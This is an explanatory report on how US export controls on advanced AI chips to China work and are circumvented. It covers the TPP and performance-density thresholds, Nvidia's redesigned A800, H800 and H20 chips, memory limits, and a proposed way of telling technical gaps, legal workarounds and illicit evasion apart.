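# How export controls on AI chips are circumvented: technical gaps, legal workarounds and illicit evasion

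## What the chip controls restrict and how the rules are written

An export control is a law that requires a seller to get government permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Since October 2022, the United States has applied such controls to the advanced chips used to train artificial intelligence, mainly to keep them away from China. Chinese users have still obtained computing power from these chips. In some cases, the rule's limit was based on the wrong property, so a useful chip stayed under it (a technical gap). In others, the rule didn't cover the conduct, as when a Chinese company rented chips through a third party (a legal workaround), or people broke the rule, for example by smuggling (illicit evasion). Which of these happened in a given case depends on how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency in charge, worded the rule, and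 the wording is hard to understand without knowing something about what the chips do.

### What an AI chip does

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and training and running it both consist mostly of multiplication and addition. An AI chip does huge numbers of these calculations at the same time. Nvidia, the Californian company whose chips are involved in most of the cases, first made graphics chips for computer games. ABC News, in *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), reports that researchers at the University of Toronto used Nvidia chips in 2012 to build AlexNet, a program that learned to recognise what is in a photograph, and that the company then shifted its investment towards AI.

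Training a model means running through data repeatedly and correcting the model's weights slightly each time. For a large model, this takes more arithmetic than any single chip can do in a useful time. NVIDIA's data sheet for the A100, one of the chips that the first controls targeted, gives a peak rate of 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If a model needed 10²⁵ operations to train, one A100 running constantly at that rate would take about a thousand years, while ten thousand sharing the work would take a little over five weeks.

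Real clusters are slower than that, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from other chips. *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explains that high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory layers next to the processor, shortens the wait for memory by delivering 3.35 terabytes a second, compared with 25 gigabytes for traditional memory. Chips also wait for each other because each one works out corrections from its own share of the job and has to exchange them with the others to keep the model synchronized. The A100 does this at 600 gigabytes a second over Nvidia's own connection, NVLink, and at 64 over a standard one. How useful a chip is for training therefore depends on at least three speeds (arithmetic, memory, and the links between chips), and anyone drafting a limit has to choose which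 of them to measure.

### What the government says the controls are for

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls, and has justified them on military grounds from the start. BIS's first rule in the series, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), said that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to speed up military decisions, design and test nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and monitor its own citizens. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tied the case more closely to AI, arguing that models trained on such chips could improve the design of those weapons. The newest rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), adds cyber-espionage, "algorithmic theft" and disinformation to the dangers.

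Outside observers see a broader aim. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes an effort to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can get for frontier models, including civilian ones. CSIS quotes then national security adviser Jake Sullivan, who said in September 2022 that the United States should secure "as large a lead as possible" in technologies like AI.

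A leak can undermine one aim without undermining the other. If a Chinese shopping company trains a chatbot on restricted chips, that undermines the broad aim but perhaps not the narrow one. BIS argued in 2022 that civilian and military uses are hard to separate in China because the Chinese government works to remove the barriers between commercial research and the defence industry. BIS has not applied that argument in every case, since the 2026 rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks what an online shop or social network shows its users.

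### When a transaction needs a licence

BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), mainly through licences, each of which permits a particular export or other regulated activity. A licence requirement is less strict than a ban, and its effect depends largely on whether BIS reviews applications under a presumption of denial, under a presumption of approval, or case by case. In 2022 most applications to send advanced chips to China faced a presumption of denial. The EAR also contain licence exceptions, which let a seller proceed without applying if the transaction meets stated conditions.

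The controls apply only to items that are "subject to the EAR". According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Steps for Using the EAR*, American-origin goods are subject to the regulations wherever they are, and so are foreign goods that contain more than a set share of controlled American parts. Those two tests alone would leave much of the chip trade uncovered, because a chip made in Taiwan and shipped to Shanghai may never enter the United States and may contain no American parts.

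Under the foreign direct product rule, a foreign-made item can be subject to the EAR if it is the direct product of US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose major equipment is such a product. The rule has several versions, each with its own conditions about the item, the destination or the buyer. BIS created two of them in October 2022, one for advanced computing and one for supercomputers. These two apply widely because American firms supply so much of the software and equipment used to design and make chips. CSIS lists Synopsys and Cadence among the leaders in design software, and Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA among the leaders in manufacturing equipment.

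For an item within US jurisdiction, BIS tells exporters to ask what it is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. The answer to any one of these questions can trigger a licence requirement. A fifth question covers conduct, such as financing or freight forwarding, in support of weapons proliferation.

The exporter finds the item on the Commerce Control List, where every entry has a code (3A090 for advanced AI chips), and then checks whether that entry requires a licence for the destination. Exporters classify items themselves, and a mistake does not remove the licence requirement. In 2022 the new chip requirement applied to China. In 2023 BIS extended it to further groups of countries, 43 more by CSIS's count, to stop chips from reaching China through them. The most important group is Country Group D:5, which contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including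 China. The 2023 rule set a presumption of denial for D:5 and Macau and a presumption of approval for other destinations, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in D:5 or Macau.

End-user controls restrict exports according to who the buyer is. Exports to organisations on BIS's Entity List need a licence, which BIS usually refuses. CSIS's *Addressing Gaps in U.S. Export Controls* gives the example of iFlytek, a partly state-owned Chinese voice recognition company that the United States listed in 2019 for its role in the surveillance of Uyghurs. In October 2022 BIS extended the licence requirements for iFlytek and 27 other listed organisations in China to more foreign-made goods. Since 2023, unlisted buyers with a Chinese headquarters or parent have also needed a licence for advanced chips, even in countries where other buyers need none. BIS gives the example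 of a Chinese cloud provider with servers abroad.

An end-use control is a licence requirement that depends on what the item will be used for. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Supercomputer," "advanced-node integrated circuits," and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* is a typical example. It requires a licence even for many chips too weak for the 3A090 entry if the seller knows that they will go into a supercomputer in China. BIS may also tell a single company that a particular sale needs a licence because of the risk of diversion to such a use, but companies that receive no such notice must still follow the rule. The 2026 remote access rule is written the same way and applies to data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies from D:5 countries.

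Such a control binds only a seller who has "knowledge", which has a broader meaning in law than in everyday use. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines it to include both certainty about a fact and "an awareness of a high probability" that the fact exists or will occur. Officials can infer that awareness if a person consciously disregards known facts or wilfully avoids them. A seller who avoids asking an obvious question therefore counts as knowing the answer, though one deceived by convincing papers probably does not. To reduce honest ignorance, BIS publishes "red flags", warning signs that should prompt a seller to investigate. It added five in 2023 and, by CSIS's count, eight more in 2024.

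### How the rules measure a chip

The 3A090 entry rests on two quantities. Its full text as of February 2025 appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The first quantity is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical maximum number of times per second, in trillions, that the chip can perform the step D = A × B + C. The factor of 2 is there because the industry counts this step as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. The bit length is the length of the longest input to the multiplication. If a chip has several processing units, their scores are added together.

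Data sheets normally count both operations already, so the A100's figure is 312 × 16 = 4,992. That is 4 per cent above the limit of 4,800, which BIS illustrates with a chip that does 300 trillion operations a second at 16 bits.

Multiplying by the bit length stops a manufacturer from lowering the score by quoting a different number format. At 8 bits the A100 runs twice as fast as at 16, performing 624 trillion operations a second, and 624 × 8 is again 4,992. If formats give different scores, the highest counts. NVIDIA also advertises 624 trillion operations a second at 16 bits for "sparse" data, in which the chip can skip many of the zeros. That figure would double the score to 9,984, but BIS counts only the rate for dense data.

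The second quantity relates the score to the amount of silicon:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

A die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. The applicable area includes only logic dies with non-planar transistors, the raised, three-dimensional kind that advanced factories make. Together, the two quantities define two classes of controlled chip.

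| Class | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

A data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,400 and a silicon area of 400 square millimetres has a density of 6.0, which puts it in class a. With the same TPP and an area of 800 square millimetres, the density is 3.0 and the chip is in class b. At 1,600 square millimetres, the density is 1.5, below every threshold in the table. A chip with a TPP under 4,800 is also exempt from both classes if its maker neither designs nor markets it for data centres. Many gaming graphics cards qualify for this exemption.

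These formulas measure only arithmetic speed, but training also depends on interconnect bandwidth, the speed of the links between chips, and on memory bandwidth. The 2022 rule also limited interconnect bandwidth, but BIS dropped that limit a year later, after Nvidia had designed chips to stay below it. Since December 2024, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) has needed a licence for D:5 countries if it delivers more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. This limit applies to memory sold separately, not to memory packaged with a processor.

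### The rules in order

A rule does not cover purchases made before it takes effect, so its timing matters. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has mostly used "interim final rules", which it issues before inviting public comment. When companies asked for more notice, BIS replied that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile supercomputer parts and buy chipmaking equipment.

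The newest rule, from November 2026, uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where earlier rules used "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI", so its "SI semiconductors" are AI chips. The change follows an executive order of 29 September 2026, announced in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), that replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence".

- October 2022: BIS requires licences for advanced AI chips bound for China and adds the supercomputer end-use control.
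- October 2023: BIS replaces the interconnect limit with performance density and extends the controls to more countries and to Chinese-owned buyers abroad (in force from 17 November).
- December 2024: the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) adds controls on HBM and new foreign direct product rules aimed at advanced chipmaking.
- January 2025: BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, and a day later the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) orders chip factories to check their customers more closely.
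- May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- January 2026: BIS opens the way to case-by-case licences for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips, as ABC News reports.
- November 2026: the remote access rule takes effect on the 19th and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

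## The three categories and how to tell them apart

*Where the Chips Fall*, a CSIS guide by Barath Harithas and Andreas Schumacher, sorts the failures of the 2022 controls into three categories. "Technical gaps" came from "technocratic blind spots" and relying too much on fixed criteria. "Legal circumvention" meant that companies stayed just under the thresholds while complying with the letter of the law. "Illicit evasion" meant illegal acts such as smuggling.

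These categories overlap because they classify different things. A technical gap is a fault in the rule, legal circumvention is something a company does, and illicit evasion is defined by whether the act was legal. When Nvidia redesigned two chips for China to stay under the 2022 limit on link speed, it legally circumvented the rule by using a technical gap in it. CSIS discusses that limit under both headings.

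### A test in two questions

Asking two questions in order removes most of the overlap:

1. Did the conduct break the rule as written on that date?
2. If not, did the rule measure the wrong thing, or did it measure the right thing but not reach this conduct?

A case is illicit evasion if someone broke the rule to obtain restricted chips, by smuggling them, lying about the buyer or skipping a required licence. It is a technical gap if the conduct was lawful because the rule measured the wrong thing, leaving a chip or process useful for advanced AI outside the limit. It is a legal workaround if the rule measured the right thing but didn't apply to that place, company, service or date.

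Question 2 is the harder one, and it helps to imagine that BIS had applied the same limit to every country, buyer and service from the start. Nvidia could still have sold its redesigned chips, so the problem there was the limit itself. A Chinese company renting A100s in a Malaysian data centre would have needed permission, so the problem in that case was the rule's scope. A better formula would not have affected the rental, because the A100 was already over the limit.

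Each category needs a different remedy. To close a technical gap, BIS has to change what it measures or where it sets the limit. To stop a legal workaround, it has to extend the rule. Illicit evasion is already forbidden, so stopping it takes enforcement through inspections, investigations and better information about where chips are. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* describes a case in which US prosecutors say a network put a fictitious brand on AI chips and declared them as "adapters", a deception that a lower performance limit would not have stopped.

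A simpler division into legal and illegal methods loses this information. Yuan (2025), in *Closing the Loopholes*, distinguishes loopholes from illegal tactics and counts both cloud rental and weakened chips as loopholes. But Yuan's proposed remedies still fall into three groups: for weakened chips, frequent updates to the limits; for cloud rental, a law extending the controls to remote access; and for smuggling, stricter checks on buyers of large quantities.

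The categories don't match their remedies perfectly. The Bureau of Industry and Security now requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, exempting American-owned buyers, because it sees a higher-than-normal risk that chips sent there will be diverted. This extends the rule's scope, but much of the purpose is to make smuggling harder. A shipment declared for a Malaysian buyer generally needed no licence before, and officials can now examine an application before the chips leave. Sending those chips on to China without a licence was already illegal, so it still counts as illicit evasion.

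One difficulty with Question 1 is that the answer can depend on the date of the sale. In November 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) suspended a rule that had extended its controls on certain listed companies to their affiliates. The suspension was to last until 9 November 2026 unless BIS extended it. The same sale to an unlisted affiliate could therefore break the rule before the suspension but not during it.

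Lawyers may also disagree about what the rules already prohibited. BIS calls the 2026 remote access control "a logical extension of existing controls", which suggests that the existing ones did not cover the conduct. But Morrison Foerster finds that the same rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legality of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies remotely. Until a court or BIS settles such a point, it may be impossible to answer question 1 with certainty.

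### Sorting the CSIS examples again

The test moves several of the cases that Harithas and Schumacher discuss.

| Case | Heading in the CSIS guide | Broke the rule at the time? | Repair | Category under the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's redesigned chips | Legal circumvention | No | Measure | Technical gap |
| Purchases by Chinese subsidiaries abroad | Illegal evasion | No, if the chips stayed abroad | Scope | Legal workaround |
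| Stockpiling before a rule took effect | Illegal evasion | No | Scope (date) | Legal workaround |
| Chipmaking tools from overseas factories | Legal circumvention | No | Scope | Legal workaround |
| Sales to unlisted Huawei affiliates | Incomplete blacklists | No | Scope | Legal workaround |
| Sales of high-bandwidth memory before the 2024 limit | Technical gaps | No | Measure | Technical gap |
| Smuggling of chips and servers | Illegal evasion | Yes | Enforcement | Illicit evasion |

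CSIS is most misleading where it classes subsidiaries and stockpiling as evasion. The 2022 chip requirement covered exports to China, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in another country could often buy chips and use them there without a licence. Early stockpiling was also lawful. CSIS may have counted subsidiaries as evasion because BIS's 2023 fix was also meant to stop chips from moving on to China, and a subsidiary that forwarded its chips to China did break the rule. But anyone who took the label at face value might have called for more investigators, even though many of these cases involved no violation.

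A smaller problem is that CSIS lists under "technical gaps" the possibility that manufacturers could "simply understate" a chip's link speed. A manufacturer that did this in export paperwork would be making a false statement, which is a violation even if the limit was poorly designed. A better example of a gap is selling a truthfully described chip whose link speed the buyer could raise afterwards.

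By its 2024 update, the guide had two more headings, one for incomplete blacklists and one for weak end-use restrictions. The second covers two plants owned by the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, one making advanced chips and the other making older types. An overhead track carried silicon wafers between them, so they were in effect a single factory, but a seller could treat the plant making older chips as a separate, permitted customer. BIS responded by making a physical connection to an advanced plant a red flag. Whether a sale of equipment to the plant making older chips was a workaround or a violation depends largely on what the seller knew.

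### The comparison with tax

Tax lawyers similarly distinguish avoidance, which is legal, from evasion, which is not. TaxWatch's *What is Tax Avoidance?* quotes the British tax authority's definition of avoidance as bending the rules to gain an advantage "that Parliament never intended". Technical gaps and legal workarounds correspond to avoidance, and illicit evasion corresponds to tax evasion. The match isn't exact, because an exporter can break the EAR by mistake, while KPMG's *Avoidance and evasion* describes tax evasion as always deliberate and criminal.

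The intent behind a rule also matters for chips. CSIS notes that US policy in 2022 was designed to let American companies keep selling less advanced chips to China. A chip below the limit is therefore a technical gap only if it is still useful for the kind of AI that the rule was meant to restrict. Yuan reports that MetaX and Enflame, two Chinese chip designers, submitted less powerful designs to the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to comply with US restrictions. If the resulting chips are weak enough, the control has worked. Because usefulness is a matter of degree, the line between a technical gap and ordinary compliance will always be somewhat unclear.

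In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Superior Oil Co. v. Mississippi Ex Rel. Knox* (1930), Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes addressed whether it matters that a company was trying to get round the law. Mississippi taxed distributors on each gallon of gasoline they sold. Superior Oil delivered gasoline to fish packers at their wharves in Biloxi, and the packers took it on their own boats to shrimp fishermen off Louisiana. The company had each boat's master sign a paper stating that the gasoline remained the company's property until it reached Louisiana. It hoped this would turn a local sale into interstate commerce, which the state could not tax.

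Holmes called Superior Oil's wish to evade the tax "immaterial". He wrote that a line in the law means "you intentionally may go as close to it as you can" without passing it. The company still lost, because the buyers held the gasoline from the moment it reached the wharf and the paperwork did not change the sale.

Both halves of the decision help in thinking about chips, though it has no direct authority over export law. Nvidia's redesigned chips really did have slower links, so they were permitted whatever Nvidia's motive. A front company that buys chips only to pass them to a buyer in China is more like the paper from Biloxi.

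The line between avoidance and evasion may be unclear. The summary printed with the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bullen v. Wisconsin* (1916) calls an act an evasion if it falls on the wrong side of the line "as indicated by the policy", even if the letter of the law does not put it there. Tax Justice Network's *Tax avoidance and tax evasion* objects that much so-called avoidance is in a grey area, and that people learn whether it was legal only after a court challenge. This is also a fair objection to question 1, as the dispute over earlier remote access illustrates.

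Some legal theorists doubt that better drafting could ever remove workarounds. Katz and Sandroni (2022), in *Circumvention of Law and the Hidden Logic Behind it*, treat a law as a function L that picks out, from any set of available options, the ones that are legal. Suppose criminals threaten someone with severe pain unless that person helps to rob a bank. The defence of duress makes it legal to help (h) or to endure the pain (p). If the threat is only to destroy a manuscript (m), helping is illegal. A choice between the pain and the manuscript affects only the person choosing, so both options are legal:

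L({h, p}) = {h, p}
L({h, m}) = {m}
L({p, m}) = {p, m}

No single ranking of the options can produce these results, because it would have to put h level with p and p level with m, but m above h. Katz and Sandroni show that where no such ranking exists, people can sometimes make an illegal option legal by adding or removing an alternative. For example, helping with the robbery is illegal for someone who could give up the manuscript instead, but becomes legal once the manuscript is out of reach. They argue that every reasonable legal system has this weakness, and that rules against evasion can reduce it but not eliminate it.

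This is a reason to expect some lawful workarounds to survive any redrafting, though BIS may still be able to close a particular one. Katz went further in *A Theory of Loopholes* (2010), rejecting the usual view that loopholes arise because rules cover too much or too little for their purpose. Chip controls seem to fit the usual view better, since the 2022 link-speed limit, for instance, covered too little.

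### How far "legal" protects a workaround

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) make intent to evade an offence, although Holmes thought that such intent did not matter. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 764* lists the violations. Section 764.2(h) forbids anyone to take any action "with intent to evade" the regulations, an order or licence under them, or the Export Control Reform Act, the statute behind them.

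Read broadly, this clause could cover a company that arranges an otherwise lawful deal purely to avoid needing a licence. Read narrowly, it covers only evasion of a requirement that applies to the company, so a deal outside the rule is safe. The government's response to Nvidia's redesigned chips fits the narrow reading better. CSIS quotes Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, as saying that if a company redesigned a chip around a cut line to enable AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day." She was threatening to change the rule, not to prosecute under the existing one. A court could still read the clause more broadly than officials did.

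Under other clauses of section 764.2, nobody may buy, sell, store, use, finance or service an item subject to the EAR with knowledge that a violation has occurred or is about to occur in connection with it. A data centre that rents out chips it knows were smuggled therefore commits a violation, even if its business is otherwise lawful. The EAR also ban false or misleading statements, including those that reach BIS through another person.

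These statements remain in effect after the sale. If a buyer truthfully declares that it will use chips in its own data centre in Thailand and later decides to send them to China, it must tell BIS of the change in writing immediately. If it doesn't, a purchase that began lawfully can become a violation. Criminal penalties apply only to wilful violations and are up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million. BIS can also impose civil penalties or bar a company from dealing in items subject to the EAR.

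"Legal" and "illicit" here refer to US law. Reselling a restricted chip inside China may break no Chinese law. Gamers Nexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), an investigation by a computer hardware outlet, found middlemen connecting buyers with suppliers in what it described as "just a market" from the Chinese side. It also found repair shops that sometimes worked on restricted chips as part of their ordinary business. The US ban on dealing in items with knowledge of a violation applies to any "person", including people in China, but US officials have little means of enforcing it there.

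### Diversion, licensed sales, Chinese chips and better software

Of the four other things people often discuss together with circumvention, the closest to it is diversion, the movement of a lawfully exported item to a user or country for which it was not authorised. Diversion is one form of illicit evasion. Smuggling chips straight from California to China under a false label is also illicit evasion, but it isn't diversion, because the export was never lawful. Renting out a chip isn't diversion either if the chip stays with its authorised owner. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) correctly uses the broader word when it describes remote computing as a way for restrictions to be "circumvented".

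Licensed sales are not circumvention, even though they supply China with computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), for example, introduced the case-by-case reviews under which such sales can be approved. Under conditions published in the Federal Register, a seller's shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of its shipments of that product to customers for use in the United States. The recipient must also screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. According to Morrison Foerster, the chips must also be independently tested in the United States and face a 25 per cent tariff when they enter the country.

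The government chose this policy, though critics may think it unwise. TaxWatch makes a similar point about ISAs, British accounts in which people can invest £20,000 a year free of tax on the profits. Using an ISA isn't avoidance, even though some people consider the tax break unreasonable. However, a buyer that breaks the conditions of its licence has violated the EAR, which is illicit evasion.

Domestic substitution means that China designs and makes its own chips in place of American ones. It can reduce the effect of the controls without anyone getting round them, but it is rarely purely domestic. In 2023 the phone maker Huawei released a handset with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, although the US controls aimed to hold Chinese production at a less advanced level. According to CSIS, SMIC did this with an older type of lithography machine, using several simpler exposures to print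 one fine pattern. The processor was a Chinese substitute, but the machine was foreign. If SMIC could buy it lawfully because regulators underestimated what it could do when they set the equipment limit, the purchase exploited a technical gap.

Efficiency gains in software let a developer train a better model on the same chips. They weaken every control, and changing a rule's measure, scope or enforcement doesn't undo them. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, drew attention in early 2025 by matching leading models at what appeared to be a fraction of the cost. Yuan reports that the company said it trained its model on about 2,000 H800s, one of Nvidia's redesigned chips. DeepSeek's more efficient training was not circumvention, but the H800s reached China through a technical gap.

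## Technical gaps: limits that miss what makes a chip useful for AI

DeepSeek could buy its H800s legally because the 2022 rule covered only chips that met two thresholds. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required a licence for a chip bound for China if it exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and also scored at least 4,800 on a measure of arithmetic performance, an early version of what BIS now calls total processing performance (TPP). A chip below either threshold was not subject to the new requirement, however far it exceeded the other.

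### Link speed: the A800 and H800

The A100 reached both limits, with links of 600 gigabytes a second and a TPP of 4,992. Nvidia needed to lower only one of them, and it chose the link speed. CSIS gives a speed of 400 for the A800, the Chinese version of the A100, and 300 for the H800, the Chinese version of the newer H100. The H100 itself has links of 900, according to NVIDIA's data sheet. Its advertised rate of 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second is for sparse data, and BIS counts the dense rate, which is half as high. That gives a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the limit. The H800 kept the same arithmetic rate but remained legal because its links were slower.

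Slowing the links between chips slows training by a smaller proportion. In an invented example, a group of H100s spends 90 milliseconds of each training step on arithmetic and 10 on exchanging corrections. At a third of the link speed, the exchange takes 30 milliseconds and the whole step takes 120, a fifth longer. Cutting the arithmetic speed to a third instead would stretch the step to 280 milliseconds. A model spread over more chips would spend a larger share of its time communicating, but programmers can hide some of the delay by starting the exchange before the arithmetic has finished. BIS concluded in 2023 that chips outside its limits could be "nearly comparable" for training AI models.

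CSIS suggests that sellers could also have marketed chips with "configurable" speeds, which buyers would raise after the sale. The rule left less room for this than CSIS implies, because it covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the restricted speed. A chip that buyers could raise to that speed with software was therefore covered from the start, and only one that needed a hardware change would have escaped the rule.

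Nvidia maintained that it had followed the law, saying in 2022 that the A800 met the government's test and could not be programmed to exceed it. Rhodium Group's *All In US Places a Big Bet with October 17 Controls* (2023) records that Intel took the same course with a cut-down version of its Gaudi2 chip. Gina Raimondo responded in December 2023 by threatening to control redesigned chips at once. In remarks that month on China's progress, quoted by CSIS (2025), she said, "No way are we going to let them catch up." A new rule had already stopped sales of the A800 and H800, so in practice her warning applied to Nvidia's next designs.

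### Performance density: the H20

That new rule, from October 2023, replaced the limit on link speed with one on performance density. The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted to stop buyers from "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips" that together matched a restricted one.

The rule still allows data-centre chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more if they use enough silicon, although CSIS describes the change as a cut in the limit from 4,800 to 1,600. A chip with a TPP from 1,600 to just under 2,400 stays outside the limits if its density is below 3.2. From 2,400 to just under 4,800, the density has to be below 1.6. Dividing a chip's TPP by the density limit gives the minimum area of silicon it needs. That minimum is about 750 square millimetres just below a TPP of 2,400 and jumps to 1,500 at 2,400.

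TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) gives the H100 a density of 19.4, which implies a die of about 816 square millimetres. The most powerful chip the rule allows with a die that size has a TPP a little below 2,400. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, is very close to that limit. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* lists its speed as 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 148 × 16 = 2,368. TweakTown puts its density at 2.9, which implies that the H20 uses about as much silicon as the H100 but does less than a sixth of the arithmetic.

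| Class | TPP condition | Does 2,368 meet it? | Density condition | Does 2.9 meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | No | any | Yes |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | Yes | 5.92 or more | No |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | No | 1.6 to below 5.92 | Yes |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | Yes | 3.2 to below 5.92 | No |

A chip has to meet both conditions in the same row to fall into that class, and the H20 fails one in every row. In the third row it misses by 32 points, or 1.3 per cent. Chiao (2023), in *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)*, noted that a TPP of 2,400 is 150 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and that the H20 was already rumoured to reach 148. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023), in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, described Nvidia as "perfectly straddling the line". They published on 9 November 2023, eight days before the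 rule took effect, when Nvidia already had samples of the H20 and two smaller chips.

Nvidia made no comparable cut to the rest of the chip. The H20's links run at 900 gigabytes a second, the same as the H100's, because BIS no longer limited link speed. The H20's memory delivers 4.0 terabytes a second, compared with 3.35 for the H100. Neither the 2022 nor the 2023 rule limited memory speed, and the 2022 rule expressly excluded traffic to ordinary working memory from its link-speed figure.

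### Why memory speed matters

Memory speed matters most during inference, when people use a trained model. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's weights from memory. For a model with 70 billion one-byte weights, the H20 can read all 70 gigabytes in 17.5 milliseconds and the H100 in 20.9. Each token also requires about 140 billion arithmetic operations, two per weight, which the H20 finishes in half a millisecond. Reading memory takes up nearly all of the H20's time, so its weak arithmetic hardly matters.

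The H20 loses this advantage when a chip serves many users at once. The chip can then read each weight once and use it for all of them, so the amount of arithmetic grows with the number of users while the amount of weight data it reads stays the same. In this example, the H20 is faster for up to about 44 users at a time, and the H100 is faster beyond that. Real systems also have to read a separate record of each user's conversation, which makes memory more important again. In training, the chip applies the same weights to thousands of tokens at a time, so the H100's far faster arithmetic usually makes it faster overall.

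Patel and colleagues reported that the H20 was over 20 per cent faster than the H100 at inference with language models. In 2023, inference played little part in building the most advanced models, so this might have seemed a modest concession. According to *The H20 Problem*, by the Washington think tank IFP, developers later began to use inference to generate training data and to run reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 also improve their answers by doing much more computation before they reply.

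IFP counted more than 1.3 million H20s, worth over $16 billion, in pending orders from the Chinese companies ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. Those chips would equal about 194,000 H100s in arithmetic performance, the measure the rule used, but about 1.55 million in memory bandwidth, eight times as many.

BIS first restricted the H20 through the supercomputer end-use control, which also covers chips too weak for the 3A090 entry. IFP calculated that the buyers could avoid the control only by splitting the order among about 500 data centres, each with fewer than about 2,700 H20s. According to an editor's note, Nvidia disclosed shortly after IFP published that the government had told it H20 exports violated the supercomputer restriction. That was in April 2025, about 17 months after the first reports of the chip. The government let shipments resume later that year, and Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators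 criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* covers the objections in Congress.

### High-bandwidth memory

By then the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had already begun to control memory in a different product, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sold separately. In December 2024, its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* set the licence threshold at a bandwidth density of 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. A stack with an area of 100 square millimetres reaches this at 200 gigabytes a second. BIS chose density because manufacturers could avoid a limit on total bandwidth by using more, smaller stacks at little extra cost. Splitting a stack into two, each with half the area and half the bandwidth, leaves the density unchanged and so doesn't avoid the threshold.

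The rule covers any memory above the limit, even if it does not follow the industry's HBM standard, which makes the rule harder to avoid by renaming a product or changing its design slightly. BIS noted that every HBM stack then in production exceeded the limit. CSIS describes the rule as a ban on HBM2E, a version of the second generation of HBM, and everything after it, though the legal text does not mention generations.

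The rule targeted Chinese AI chips, which depended on imported memory. CSIS reports that Huawei's leading AI processors used HBM2E from Samsung and that Chinese manufacturers had not yet mastered that generation. BIS had few sellers to watch, because three companies supplied the whole HBM market in 2023: SK Hynix with 53 per cent, Samsung with 38 and Micron with 9. But IFP says that news of the plan leaked almost six months early, giving Huawei time to stockpile.

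BIS excluded HBM packaged with a processor from its HBM controls because it expected the processor's own classification to address any concern. This failed for Nvidia's H20, which was within the limits on TPP and performance density. Chinese companies that could not buy the memory alone could still buy it as part of the H20.

IFP proposes two ways to close this gap. BIS could restrict data-centre chips packaged with any memory that would need a licence if sold separately, which would reuse an existing definition. Or it could add memory bandwidth as a third measure beside TPP and performance density. IFP considers the second option more flexible, since BIS could adjust the bandwidth limit as AI develops.

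### Many weaker chips in place of a few strong ones

Per-chip limits do not restrict how many chips a customer buys. CSIS counts this among the main oversights of the 2022 controls, because companies could train large models by "brute-forcing" the job with many weaker chips. BIS responded with a limit on performance density, but it applies only to chips with a TPP of at least 1,600. Ten chips just below that threshold together have slightly more arithmetic capacity than an H100, and the 3A090 entry covers none of them.

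The H20 needs much more power than the H100 to do the same training work. It takes about 6.7 H20s to match the arithmetic performance of one H100. At the 400 watts that Wccftech gives for each H20, they draw almost 2,700 watts, while NVIDIA's data sheet gives the H100 up to 700. A training cluster equal to 10,000 H100s would need about 27 megawatts for its chips instead of 7, before counting cooling and networking. For inference that depends on memory speed, however, H20s do slightly more work than the same number of H100s and use less power.

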